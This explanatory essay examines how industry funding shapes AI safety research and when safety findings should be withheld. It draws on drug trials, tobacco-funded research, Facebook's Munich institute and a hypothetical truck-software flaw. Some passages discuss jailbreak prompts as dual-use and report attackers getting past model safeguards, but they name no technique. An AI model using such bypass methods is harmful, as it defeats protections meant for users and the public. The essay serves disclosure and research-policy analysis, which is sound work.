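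A group that hopes to keep its sponsor's support may do this without being asked. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) argues more broadly that even if funding doesn't directly affect what individual scholars write, it lets technology companies shape the debate by promoting some voices at the expense of others.

Both arguments can be right, since one is about whether the published work is sound and the other is about which work gets done. A gap in the research matters less when someone else can fill it. The public loses little from the group's caution if a government laboratory can test the three hazards, but the questions may stay unanswered for years if only the manufacturer has the necessary data.

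### The Cochrane review of drug and device studies

Medicine offers the best evidence of a funding effect, a statistical association between who paid for a study and what it concluded. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, and trials of the same kind of drug are often similar enough to compare. Researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

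In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined many of these comparisons in a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. The review included 75 studies, which together covered more than 8,000 trials. A typical study sorted drug or device trials by funder and counted how many favoured the product.

Trials paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, with a margin of error from 1.19 to 1.37, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independently funded trials favoured a product, about 64 of 100 company-funded trials would report good results and about 67 would draw good conclusions. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* recounts that an earlier edition of the review also found company-funded studies less likely to report harms, but the 2017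 estimate was too imprecise to confirm this.

Lundh and colleagues found little sign of poor methods that could explain this pattern. Company-funded trials did about as well as the others on standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of them afterwards. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment.

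These checks assess how well researchers carried out a trial, but not whether the question they tested was fair. A company can compare its new drug with too low a dose of a competitor's drug, or choose an outcome on which its own drug is likely to do well, and the trial can still pass every ordinary test of quality. A company can also stop funding a line of research after a discouraging start.

Openness helps with some of these problems. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded trials than in other trials, and a careful reader can spot a mismatch by comparing the two parts of a paper. A specialist may also notice that the competitor's dose was too low, but she still won't know how the drugs compare at the proper dose unless someone pays for another trial.

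Publishing a trial's full plan, or protocol, doesn't seem to be enough to remove the association between industry funding and results that favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only five trials shared their data, too few to tell whether open data would help.

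Part of the funding effect may be innocent. A company pays for a large trial when earlier research suggests that its drug works, so its trials should succeed more often even without bias. This explanation is less convincing when the result depends heavily on assumptions. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed economic studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. Every study sponsored by a drug company found that the statin in question was good value compared with the alternatives, including competing statins. Such studies combine trial results with assumptions about prices and future illness. An author can disclose every assumption and still choose the ones that suit the sponsor.

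The size of the effect in medicine is a poor guide to its size in AI safety. Lundh and colleagues reviewed trials in which a company usually had one product at stake. Much AI safety research develops general methods, such as Marabou, and so is closer to basic science, where less is known about the effects of company money. The comparison with medicine is much better for studies of whether one company's model is safer than another's.

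### How published tobacco research helped the industry

Cigarette companies benefited from research they didn't keep secret. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, they placed an advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They also set up a body, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent scientists. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) retells this history to compare tobacco companies with technology companies.

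By 1986 the council could claim that the industry had spent more than $130 million on independent research that produced nearly 2,600 papers. Distinguished scientists advised it, and much of the research was good. But most of the council's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who controlled the funding, usually lawyers, refused proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive or that smoking was dangerous. They looked for projects that might link lung cancer to something other than smoking, such as keeping pet birds, and otherwise preferred to fund research on the basic biology of cancer.

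A paper on how cancer cells divide could be accurate and useful to doctors and still help the industry, because it added to the papers that companies cited as proof that they were looking for answers. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi over the harm cigarettes cause, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the council's grants. The industry could not have used secret research this way, so it had good reason to want the papers published.

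The council's reasons for rejecting proposals became public only through lawsuits in the 1990s, decades after the first grants. Open papers, data and code would not have revealed how the council chose projects, but a public list of rejected proposals might have.

A funder can also punish a university for something unrelated to its research, and rules about publication can't prevent that. Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding for an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

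The comparison between tobacco and AI has limits, several of which Abdalla and Abdalla accept. Tobacco companies privately knew that smoking was dangerous, and court documents revealed what they intended. No similar collection of documents exists for technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that those companies set out to manipulate academics. Tobacco lawyers also chose the projects, whereas Stanford's faculty decide how to spend membership fees. The tobacco history shows that published research can serve a sponsor, but not how often it does so in AI.

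### How many AI academics have had company money

To measure technology companies' involvement, Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether research faculty in four leading computer science departments had received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. The departments were at Stanford, Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto. Of 267 professors, 77 had received one, 72 had not, and 118 had published too little about their funding to tell.

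The 52% figure leaves out these 118 professors. The share would be 29% if none of them had received company money and 73% if all of them had. The figure also covers whole careers, so a small award from 15 years earlier counted as much as a current grant that paid for most of a laboratory.

Of the 33 professors with known funding who had written at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015, 19 (58%) had received company money. The share was the same among all professors working on AI (48 of 83). Abdalla and Abdalla treat the ethicists' funding as a sign that companies can influence what ethicists study, but companies may have funded AI researchers in general rather than ethicists in particular.

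The figures are much higher when they include former jobs, internships and support during graduate study. By that measure, 84% of all professors with known funding had a financial tie to one of the companies, as did 32 of the 33 who had written about ethics. Mohamed Abdalla would count too, since he discloses an internship at Google.

Abdalla and Abdalla measured professors' exposure to company money. They didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so their study can't show whether the money affected that writing. Their data also stop in 2020, before the release of ChatGPT, and cover only elite universities, which probably attract more company money than most.

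### What companies and universities study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the subjects that companies and universities research. They collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and Berkeley. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of these papers as research on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for joint papers, so a paper with four authors, two from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for the company.

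Safety and reliability were the subject of 16% of companies' papers and 12% of universities' papers. In their safety research, companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Universities did most of the research on bias, such as whether a model treats people differently because of their race or income.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words about risks that arise once a product is in use. About 6% of academic papers and 4% of company papers matched. The table gives the number of academic and company papers on each subject, and the share of each group's total (3,578 academic papers and 1,527 company papers).

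| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Hospitals, clinicians and health insurance | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery of users and addictive design | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
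| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Some of the pattern fits commercial interest. Companies gave twice as much attention as universities to false statements and coding errors, which make a product less useful to customers, and about a third as much to misinformation, which mainly hurts other people. But universities were no more interested than companies in persuasion and addictive design, the topics a company might have the strongest reason to avoid. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

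These numbers are small and depend on the search words. A paper about patients who ask a chatbot for advice would be missing from the medical row if its title and abstract didn't mention a hospital, clinician or health insurer.

The larger problem is that Strauss and colleagues grouped papers by who wrote them, not by who paid for them. A Stanford professor with a grant from Google counts as academic. If company money has already changed what professors study, academic and company papers will look more alike, and the comparison will understate the money's effect. It could also overstate the effect, because people who already want to improve models may choose to work at companies.

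Strauss and colleagues also attribute the companies' choices to a philosophy that treats rare but catastrophic risks from the model itself as the most urgent problem. They think this philosophy spread from company laboratories to university centres, including Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. If so, a professor and a company could favour the same subjects because they share a belief, whether or not the company funds the professor.

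A better test is to follow the same researchers before and after they receive money. The Eurostars study did this and found no move to new subjects, which is some evidence against a strong effect on topics. But those academics didn't depend on their company partners for money, so they had less reason to please the companies than a laboratory that depends on company fees. The study's broad measures of subject also might not show whether a scientist had dropped one awkward question within a familiar field.

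### Facebook and the Munich ethics institute

In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Facebook (2019) called the institute independent, but also looked forward to offering an "industry perspective on academic research proposals", which it expected would make the proposals more practical. Researchers might be less willing to propose a study of Facebook's news feed if Facebook was going to comment on the proposal.

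TUM presented Facebook's money as a gift in its announcement. The institute's director, the business ethics professor Christoph Lütge, said in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* that written terms left the institute "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked, and that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. The money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers instead of permanent professorships, so the institute would be under less pressure to win more money from Facebook.

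Members of the Bavarian state parliament asked the government about the deal. In the reply, published by the Bayerischer Landtag, the science ministry admitted that it didn't have the text of the contract. It still said that Facebook could not influence the content of the research, because the university had told it that the money came without conditions.

The contract did require the university to get Facebook's written approval before appointing a different director. In the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University, criticised what he called a secret contract and accused the university that signed it of becoming an extension of Facebook's marketing.

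This clause let Facebook keep a director it liked, or reject a successor with a record of criticising the company, and the director has a large say in what an institute studies. It didn't let the company dismiss Lütge, and it gave the company no control over any paper, so his statement about the freedom to choose research could still be true. Someone who read every paper from the institute would still have needed the contract to discover Facebook's power over the choice of director, and even the ministry responsible for the university hadn't seen the contract.

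The clause proves that Facebook had a means of influence but does not prove that the company used it. The institute may well have studied what Lütge would have chosen anyway.

Facebook could also gain from the institute without changing any research. The journalist Chris Köver argued that the company had bought a fairly cheap image campaign, since many German news outlets reported its commitment to ethics. Lütge saw nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer. Virginia Dignum of Delft University of Technology warned more generally about "ethics washing", in which companies fund ethical work to avoid regulation, though she said she didn't know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. Open release doesn't do much to address that concern, because a company seeking a better reputation wants people to see the research.

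### The case for taking company money anyway

Companies have usage records, including reports of failures, and computing power that academics can't easily get elsewhere. A group that refused all contact with companies would avoid their influence but might be unable to study the systems that matter most. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical research is nearly impossible if companies won't open systems they treat as trade secrets.

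This is a good argument for access but a weaker one for funding, because a company could share data with researchers whom someone else pays. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give vetted academics limited samples of usage data, with privacy protection for users and some legal protection for the company. They think partnerships now usually restrict access heavily and require the company's approval before publication. An academic with government money and company data could therefore have less freedom than one in a Stanford group that takes membership fees.

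Other funders have preferences too. The financier Stephen Schwarzman gave $350 million towards a college of computing named after him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) criticises universities for selling ethical prestige to donors like him. Governments may favour research that helps their own industries or armed forces. Three charitable foundations funded the work of Strauss and colleagues, who concluded that outside researchers need more access to company data. A sceptic could ask whether the foundations would have welcomed the opposite conclusion as much.

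A foundation usually has no product that a study could damage, though, so its preferences are likely to leave different gaps in the research. That is a reason to have several kinds of funder, but it doesn't make company money harmless. Companies also seem to think funding matters. When the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit, criticised Google's payments to academics, Google questioned the work because the group had received money from Oracle, a competitor.

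It is harder to rule out that companies and researchers share interests. An engineer who enjoys making models more reliable may attract money from companies that want reliable models, and would have done the same research without it. The equal shares of funding among AI ethicists and other AI professors are consistent with this. Funding can still change the field without changing what any individual researcher studies. If companies fund only people who already want to study reliability, those people can hire more students, and in ten years the field will have more people who study it.

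### Mixed funding, disclosure and peer review

Evidence from medicine gives some support for mixing company money with other money. In the study of highly cited trials, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials that industry funded alone (92%), and in 85 of the 106 that it funded with others (80%). Public partners may insist on fairer comparisons, or companies may pay the full cost of the trials they are most confident about. Even with mixed funding, 80% is high. These figures cover only trial results, so we can't use them to judge whether mixed funding changes which drugs researchers test.

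Company funding can matter to the people who depend on it even when it is a minority of the budget. About a third of the money for the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, came from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla thought the institute had been largely quiet about ethical problems its funders caused. They accepted that the funders might not be the reason, but found it hard to believe that the risk of losing a third of the budget had no effect.

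Disclosure helps readers look for questions the research left out, but only if it is specific. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug. Of the 95 that declared industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor had contributed, for instance by supplying the drug, analysing data or helping to write the paper. Readers of the other 75 could not tell whether the sponsor had been involved in the analysis.

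Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to publish a complete list of past and present funders, which would also have resolved most of their 118 unknown cases. They quote the ethicist Daniel Goldberg, who regards disclosure as a poor substitute for cutting ties between professionals and industry. Disclosure can leave an incentive unchanged, because a professor who names her sponsor still needs that sponsor to renew her funding. Publishing the contract would do more, since it would reveal a clause like the one in Munich before anyone joined the institute.

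They also suggest that research on AI ethics could move out of computer science departments and do without company money, while technical research kept accepting it. This division would be awkward for AI safety, because searching for faults in a neural network is technical work that can embarrass a company as much as an essay on ethics can.

Peer review, in which independent experts choose the projects, deals with the choice of questions more directly. A professor no longer needs to please one company if a national agency distributes the money, as the US National Science Foundation did in its program with Amazon. Abdalla and Abdalla raise the possibility of letting companies fund only national bodies or whole departments. But the reviewers need real power. The tobacco council had eminent advisers, and its lawyers still rejected proposals. Reviewers also can't approve a study that nobody proposes,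 so it matters who writes the call for proposals, and Amazon helped write the one for its program with the National Science Foundation.

The Cochrane review compared funders, not ways of choosing projects, so it doesn't show how much peer review would help. The UK's Alignment Project could provide a direct test, because companies and independent experts could both assess proposals. If the project released both sets of scores without the applicants' names, anyone could check whether companies gave lower scores than the experts to proposals that would look for faults in the companies' own models.

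## When should AI safety results not be released in full?

Researchers have good reason to withhold part of a safety result when it would help someone cause serious harm that defenders can't yet prevent. Often they need to withhold only the most dangerous details, and only for a time. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's published terms include no such exception. Adding one could let a company hide a finding for commercial reasons by claiming that it is dangerous.

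### Why safety research is harder to release

Safety research can be more dangerous to publish than, say, a faster way to sort a list, because it often studies how a system fails, and a description of the failure can double as instructions for causing it. For example, if a paper includes requests that make a chatbot ignore its safety rules, the developer can use them to improve the chatbot, but anyone else can copy them.

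Tests of dangerous abilities raise the same problem. If researchers test whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, governments need the answer, but the model's replies may themselves be dangerous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

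Many safety results carry little risk of this kind. An attacker can use Marabou to find a failing input, as a developer can, but only if the attacker already has the neural network. Withholding results to prevent harm is also different from keeping test answers secret to protect the scores.

### Openness and the race between developers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats a developer's openness about its code, data, safety techniques, systems' abilities and goals as separate choices with different effects. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because it spreads useful technology.

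Bostrom's main concern was the last stage of a race to build AI that is far more capable than people. If every competitor has the same algorithms and code, nobody can get far ahead, and a leader that pauses to work on safety may lose its lead. In his example, the safety controls need six more months of work after the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a two-year lead could finish that work and still be ahead, but one with a three-month lead might be overtaken by a less careful competitor.

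Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much about other things. He suggested that outside reviewers may be especially useful for safety, because a team gets less objective feedback on a system's safety than on its abilities and so can fool itself more easily. This supports open academic groups, but his condition can be hard to meet. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and a better product, and a paper on the method would share both benefits with competitors.

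*International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update from the project Bengio chairs, puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, less than a year behind the leading closed models. A six-month pause would therefore use up more than half of the closed developers' lead. But a paper about one product's flaw would hardly affect that lead, so Bostrom's argument supports caution about general training methods more than about reports of faults.

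### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Whether to release a single paper in full depends on how much it would help attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they didn't already know about the problem, if publication leads more people to work on it, and if there is a solution they can spread easily.

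Suppose 20 people know how to misuse a model, and the developer would need 12 months to find and fix the flaw without help. The exposure is 240 attacker-months (20 × 12). If 80 more people learned the technique from a paper, but the paper led to a fix within a month, exposure would fall to 100 attacker-months. Publication would increase exposure if the fix took longer than 2.4 months. A private warning that led to a fix in one month would be better still, reducing exposure to 20 attacker-months.

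The private warning works so well here because the fix stops every attacker. If it stopped only half of them, 10 of the original 20 could still misuse the model, and publishing the technique afterwards would raise that number to 50.

Complete fixes are common in computer security. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and the repair can reach users automatically. Security researchers therefore have good reason to publish flaws after warning the software's maker.

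Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume the same, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, exploiting people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They consider only security, so a paper that slightly increased misuse could still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic benefits.

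More recent evidence suggests that flaws in the models themselves are also hard to fix. According to the 2025 update, developers had improved their defences, but sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. A developer warned about an attack may therefore only be able to make it less reliable.

AI also helps defenders. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that in 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, directly stopped attempts to exploit one. But attackers can use similar tools to find flaws. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and they treat how to shift the balance towards defenders as an open question.

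### What a release adds to what is already available

Defenders of open release object that warnings about misuse often ignore what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring marginal risk, the extra risk that open models create beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. The paper is about releasing model weights, but researchers can apply the same test to a paper. If the dangerous detail is already easy to find online, leaving it out protects few people.

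Their assessment has six steps. An analyst describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left the analysis incomplete. Those six hadn't shown an increase in risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

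The method doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Users can adapt an open image model to produce pictures of a particular person, and non-experts can then easily use the adapted version. The original developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

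The judgement about software flaws was made in February 2024, on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Bengio and colleagues have since reported that AI agents find previously unknown flaws and that state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. The 2024 judgement therefore needs checking again, though these reports don't prove that open models caused the extra risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the extra risk from open-weight models as unclear.

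Comparing each release only with what is already public can miss the combined risk of many releases. If ten groups each publish a tenth of a dangerous method, each can truthfully claim to have added little, but together they have published all of it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small marginal risks can add up. Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher shouldn't publish just because someone else soon will, and should ask which decision she would want the whole field to make.

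The risk can also change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users may weaken a model's safety protections by training it further, so a comparison on the release date doesn't settle how much harm will follow. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their method isn't enough to make the final decision, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

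### Warning developers first

Under coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the affected company about a flaw and publish after an agreed period. The deadline gives the company a reason to act. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix is ready.

This is harder in AI because one technique may work on several companies' models, and researchers often don't know whom to tell. In 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed defining AI flaws broadly, to include safety problems and other undesirable effects as well as security holes. The safe harbour that Klyman and colleagues proposed that year would protect people who report flaws, but someone also has to get the reports to the right companies.

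*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts, mostly in North America and Europe. Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure, but only three allowed anonymous reports. Eight coordinated with other organisations in some way, yet there was little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Only two forms included a question about whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, although the people who handle reports said they needed this information to decide which ones were urgent.

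FLARE-AI is a free reporting tool that turns as few as six answers into one standard report, which the researcher can send to several developers, security agencies and public databases. It doesn't store reports centrally, because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. It also directs people elsewhere if a report involves sexual images of children. Even possessing that evidence may be illegal, so a promise of open release couldn't cover it.

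Longpre and colleagues leave the length of the disclosure period to policymakers. A fixed number of days would be simple, but some flaws take a week to fix and others may never be fixed completely. A default period with a short, justified extension would suit both better, provided that the developer couldn't extend it alone.

### Releasing only part of a result

Researchers can also publish a finding without its harmful details. A paper could report that 30 of 100 attempts got past a model's safeguards and describe the kind of failure without printing the attempts. A skilled attacker might still work out the technique, but a less skilled one would find it harder. Withholding code or trained weights most hinders people who couldn't write the code or afford the training themselves. Leaving out any of this material also makes the finding harder for honest researchers to check.

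Biologists faced this problem in 2011, when two teams made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board asked them to publish their conclusions without the full methods, but no working system existed for giving the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The board changed its advice after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in 2012. AI groups should therefore decide who may see withheld details, and how, before they need to withhold anything.

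American rules that took effect in 2015 required universities with federal life-science funding to have committees review certain experiments on dangerous agents. The committees had to consider possible misuse and plan how to reduce it before the research was written up. An AI group could carry out a similar review before testing a model for a dangerous ability.

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so publishing how to make them has less defensive value. Publishing a flaw in an open-weight model raises a similar problem, because the flawed copies stay in circulation, whereas an AI company can change a model that runs on its own computers.

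Staged release means releasing something in steps and watching for misuse between them. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model to show that an attacker could easily do the same. Their work weakened the case for delay, although Shevlane and Dafoe stress that many potential attackers have less skill and computing power than the most capable ones. Staging works better for models that come in several sizes than for a single finding, which is hard to reveal gradually.

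Another option is to give the risky part only to vetted researchers. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to study how to detect such articles. The team published the code for building the model, but for several months it shared the larger versions' weights only with researchers who requested them by email. This approach lets outsiders check the work. If the company whose product failed chooses those outsiders, it can leave out its critics, so the university should set the selection criteria and publish them.

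### Who should decide?

The company that makes the product usually knows best how long a fix will take, but it also benefits if the flaw stays secret, because customers may leave when they hear about it and competitors may use the paper in their advertising. The company should therefore supply facts but not decide whether the results are released in full.

The researchers' own interests may also lead them to play down a danger so they can publish first, or to accept a long delay so that the company will renew its funding. A small university committee would be better placed to decide what to release, provided it included an outside security specialist and nobody whose laboratory depended on the company. For a flaw that affects several developers, a body such as CERT could contact them all.

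The committee could still be too cautious, because people would be more likely to blame it for an attack than for an unpublished paper. To counter this, publication could be automatic when the agreed period ended, unless the committee gave new reasons for waiting. The committee could also announce at the start that it was withholding something, as long as the announcement didn't reveal the flaw.

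Any exception makes the promise of openness less credible. Bostrom similarly argued that developers can't credibly commit to sharing advanced AI if they remain free to close their research later. A university can limit this loss of credibility by requiring the committee to name the specific dangerous detail and the harm it could cause. Harm to the company's reputation wouldn't qualify. The committee could also ask whether it would withhold the same detail if a competitor had made the product.

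### An invented flaw in a member's product

Suppose a company that makes driving software for trucks pays the Stanford Center for AI Safety $300,000 a year. A doctoral student paid from members' fees tests a version of the software that anyone can buy. The software misses a certain kind of obstacle in 60 of 2,000 recorded scenes, and she discovers that someone could cause the failure deliberately. About 4,000 trucks use the software. The company says a fix will take five months and asks her to say nothing until then.

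A company that funds research as a member of the Stanford Center for AI Safety can't keep a finding from that research secret for good, because the center promises to share all results from member funding with every member and the public. The company also can't claim the 90-day delay that Stanford allows under research contracts. It could still threaten not to renew its membership.

The terms give less guidance on how to warn the company. Coordinated disclosure means telling the company first, but Stanford's equal-access rule also covers results that a professor shares when visiting a member. If the student's professor visited the truck company to explain the flaw, a strict reading would require him to tell everyone else too. A short head start for safety reasons would probably still count as "timely" release, but the Center's terms don't mention one.

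The finding could also spread by accident. In 2024 the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Affiliates Program* offered companies research retreats twice a year and an invitation to its Slack channel. If the Center still does this, a careless remark at a retreat or on Slack could reveal the flaw to the company's competitors before anyone has fixed it.

It would also be difficult to limit who gets her search program. Any release must be open source, so a vetted researcher who received the program could pass it on to anyone. She could share it with a few people under a confidentiality agreement only if the Center didn't count that as a release. She could keep the program private under the 2026 brochure, but not under the broader promise on the Stanford Center for AI Safety website, if that promise is taken literally.

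The hardest question is how to handle the five-month delay. If the student published everything after 90 days, attackers would have about two months to use her method before the repair. But the software also fails when nobody attacks it. If the flaw caused two crashes a month, five months of silence would mean ten crashes, some of which truck operators might have prevented if they had known. She could warn operators about the obstacle within days and withhold the method for triggering the failure. The warning might lead an attacker to look for that method, but the operators' need to know seems to matter more.

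| Part of the study | A reasonable release plan | What the Center's 2026 terms settle |
|---|---|---|
| The product misses obstacles, and how often | Within days of warning the company | The public must get it, but there is no deadline |
| How to trigger the failure | After the repair, or on a fixed final date | Probably a result that must become public; no exception for hazards |
| The 60 scenes | Vetted researchers first, then the public | No specific promise about data |
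| The search program | Private until the repair | May stay private; open source if released |
| The company's request for silence | Published with the paper | Nothing |

The terms also don't specify who would decide whether to delay or withhold results. The program director has no stated role in delaying them and would have to worry about losing the company's fee. The 2024 document protected the faculty's freedom to choose their topics and methods, which would help the professor defend the study but not decide whether to withhold part of it.

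The Center could settle most of these questions in advance with a short clause that allows an early warning to the affected company, sets a maximum delay and gives the decision to people with no financial tie to that company. The clause should cover non-members' products on the same terms, so that a company can't get a longer delay by paying a membership fee.
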